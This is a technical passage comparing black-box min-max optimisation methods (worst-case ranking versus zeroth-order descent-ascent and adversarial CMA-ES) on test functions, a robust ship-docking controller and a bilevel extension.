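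On the coupled quadratic, WRA-CMA and WRA-AGA succeeded in every trial at every b. With unbounded variables, ZO-Min-Max and Adversarial-CMA-ES needed fewer evaluations at b = 1 and b = 3 but failed at b = 30 and b = 100. When x and y were limited to between −3 and 3, both already failed at b = 10. The bounds make the problem harder because y reaches its limit once an entry of x exceeds 3/b in size. At b = 10, this threshold is 0.3, so the problem resembles a bilinear game over most of the range.

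The failures of Adversarial-CMA-ES with unbounded variables fit the theory. The number of evaluations it needs grows like 1 + b² even with a good step size, and by b = 30 the expected number exceeds the budget.

The comparison is less fair to ZO-Min-Max, which ran with fixed step sizes of 0.02 for x and 0.05 for y, five random directions and μ = 0.001. Miyagi and colleagues concede that these step sizes may have caused its failures, but add that it would be slow even with well-chosen ones. Tracking the expected values of ‖x‖², xᵀy and ‖y‖² through one alternating step shows that, with these settings, the method converges in mean square only for b below about 4, so no budget would have been large enough at b = 30. With tuned equal steps, simultaneous GDA would stay well within the budget at b = 30, but not at b = 100.

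Much of the problem comes from the random directions. With exact gradients, alternating steps of 0.02 and 0.05 converge for b up to about 62. Coordinate differences with a small enough μ would therefore reach the target at b = 30 in roughly 15,000 evaluations. In the experiments, direct minimisation coped with strong coupling without any tuning for b. The experiments included neither coordinate differences nor extragradient steps, so they do not show whether direct minimisation beats the best descent-ascent methods.

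Two more functions separate the effect of coupling from other difficulties. In ‖x‖⁴/4 + b xᵀy − ‖y‖⁴/4, the curvatures vanish at the saddle point, so the interaction strength grows without limit as the iterates approach it. Both WRA variants succeeded at every b, while the two descent-ascent methods failed at every b. In the 2022 tests, raising b from 1 to 100 only about doubled the number of evaluations on this function.

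The other function has the same F as the coupled quadratic, but its curvature in y varies by a factor of about 500,000 between coordinates. WRA-CMA still succeeded at every b, whereas WRA-AGA never reached the target within the budget. Gradient ascent makes little progress in the flat directions, and this slow progress can trigger the early-stopping rule before the ranking has settled.

### When the inner search fails

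Miyagi and colleagues also ran eight functions that are not smooth and strongly convex–concave, with b = 1. ZO-Min-Max and Adversarial-CMA-ES failed on all of them. Both WRA variants solved five, including the bilinear game xᵀy on bounded ranges and two functions with kinks. The other three show what direct minimisation depends on:

| Function of x and y | Difficulty | WRA-CMA | WRA-AGA |
|---|---|---|---|
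| ‖x‖²/2 + xᵀy + ‖y‖²/2 | About a million local maxima in y | Failed | Failed |
| A function with a sine in three coordinates of y | Eight local maxima in y | Succeeded | Failed in most trials |
| ‖x‖² − 2‖y − x‖² | Estimates of F are misleading away from the pool | Failed | Succeeded |

The first function is the 20-variable version of the example without a saddle point. Each entry of y has a local maximum at both ends of its range, which makes 2²⁰ combinations. A pool of 36 searches cannot cover them all, but with five variables per player there are only 32 combinations, and WRA-AGA succeeded in that case. The entries of y do not interact in this function, so a solver designed to use that fact could find the worst case by testing each entry separately, despite the number of local maxima.

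The third function has only one local maximum in y, at y = x, and F(x) = ‖x‖² within the bounds. But if all the searches in the pool have settled near y = 0, a candidate x starts with an estimate of −‖x‖², so the candidates furthest from the minimum look best. A single improvement of y per round is not enough to correct this. WRA-CMA did better when each search had to find more improvements before the ranking, but requiring too many increased the computation per iteration. WRA-AGA avoided the problem because gradient ascent finds this worst case quickly.

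The size of the pool matters when nearby candidates have worst cases that are far apart. In the bilinear game, the worst value of y_i jumps from one end of its range to the other when x_i changes sign, and WRA-CMA failed there with a small pool. One search was enough for a function that has kinks but whose worst case stays constant near the solution.

### Docking the ship

Docking combines several of these difficulties. The worst wind can switch between onshore and offshore, and the score jumps when the ship hits the berth. Miyagi and colleagues ran 20 trials of each method for each of three kinds of uncertainty, with two million simulator runs per trial. They estimated the worst case of each resulting controller with 100 further searches from different starting points. The hybrid in the last column runs worst-case ranking, then refines the result with Adversarial-CMA-ES.

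| What is uncertain | ZO-Min-Max | Adversarial-CMA-ES | WRA-CMA and WRA-AGA | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind direction and speed (2 variables) | Mostly collisions | Collision in the median trial | No collisions | More variable results |
| Wind-force coefficients (10 variables) | Mostly collisions | One failure in 20 trials, best scores | No collisions, worse scores | Better scores in several trials |
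| Both (12 variables) | Mostly collisions | Collision in the median trial | One collision in 40 trials | Much worse median |

Worst-case ranking did better whenever the wind direction was uncertain. Miyagi and colleagues attribute this to the worst-case wind changing suddenly near the best controller. Near such a change, a method that follows a single y accounts for only one of the two worst-case winds at a time, while a pool can hold both.

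When only the force coefficients were uncertain, Adversarial-CMA-ES found better controllers than worst-case ranking. Part of this advantage came from its outer search, which uses a variant of CMA-ES that converges faster on this problem. Worst-case ranking also stopped early to allow restarts, but it still found worse controllers without that rule. The docking results therefore reflect differences between the optimisers as well as the choice between following a saddle point and minimising F.

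ZO-Min-Max again used its untuned settings, which are poorly suited to the collision penalty. If one of its five test points hits the berth and the current controller does not, the penalty alone moves x by nearly 4,000, although each parameter must lie between −1 and 1. The projection then sets almost every parameter to −1 or 1. A ranking-based search would only rank the colliding controller last.

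The hybrid's results are probably mixed because its refinement phase tests x against only a fixed list of worst cases from the ranking phase and one additional y that keeps changing. As x moves, other winds can become the worst case, and a single changing y may not cover them all. The controller can then become too specialised to the list, the weakness that led Miyagi and colleagues to reject fixed lists of winds.

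A simulator run took about 0.1 seconds, so one trial with 12 uncertain variables took about 2.3 days. Direct minimisation suits parallel computing because the inner searches for different candidates can run at the same time. With 17 outer candidates and 11 points per inner iteration, the ideal speed-up is 187-fold, which would reduce the time to about 18 minutes. Descent-ascent methods can evaluate the points of one gradient estimate in parallel, but they must take their steps one after another.

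### Extension to bilevel problems

*Accelerating Black-Box Bilevel Optimization with Rank-Based Upper-Level Value Function Approximation* (Ong and Akimoto, 2026) extends the ranking method to problems in which y optimises its own objective. Min-max problems are the special case where the two objectives are opposites. The paper's method, URA-CMA-ES, uses the same warm starts and early stopping, and ranks candidates by the upper-level objective at y's estimated response.

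They ran it on the same 11 min-max functions with 20 variables per player, b = 1 and a budget of 10⁷ evaluations. It solved nine, while two earlier bilevel methods based on CMA-ES solved five and six. Like WRA-CMA, it failed only on the function with a million local maxima and on ‖x‖² − 2‖y − x‖². Both earlier methods solved the second, so the savings from early stopping come with some loss of reliability. Ong and Akimoto measure success by the value of f at the returned pair (x, y), a weaker test than F(x) because the returned y may not be the worst case.

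On the coupled quadratic, URA-CMA-ES took a median of 197,000 evaluations, about a hundred times what tuned zeroth-order GDA should need at b = 1. It took 3.2 million on the function with eight local maxima.

Ong and Akimoto also switched off parts of the method to see what each contributes. Without early stopping, most functions took more evaluations, but ‖x‖² − 2‖y − x‖² became solvable. With a pool of one, the method failed on the bilinear game and on ‖x‖²/2 + xᵀy, where nearby candidates can have worst cases at opposite corners of the range. On most other functions, the larger pool only slightly increased the number of evaluations.
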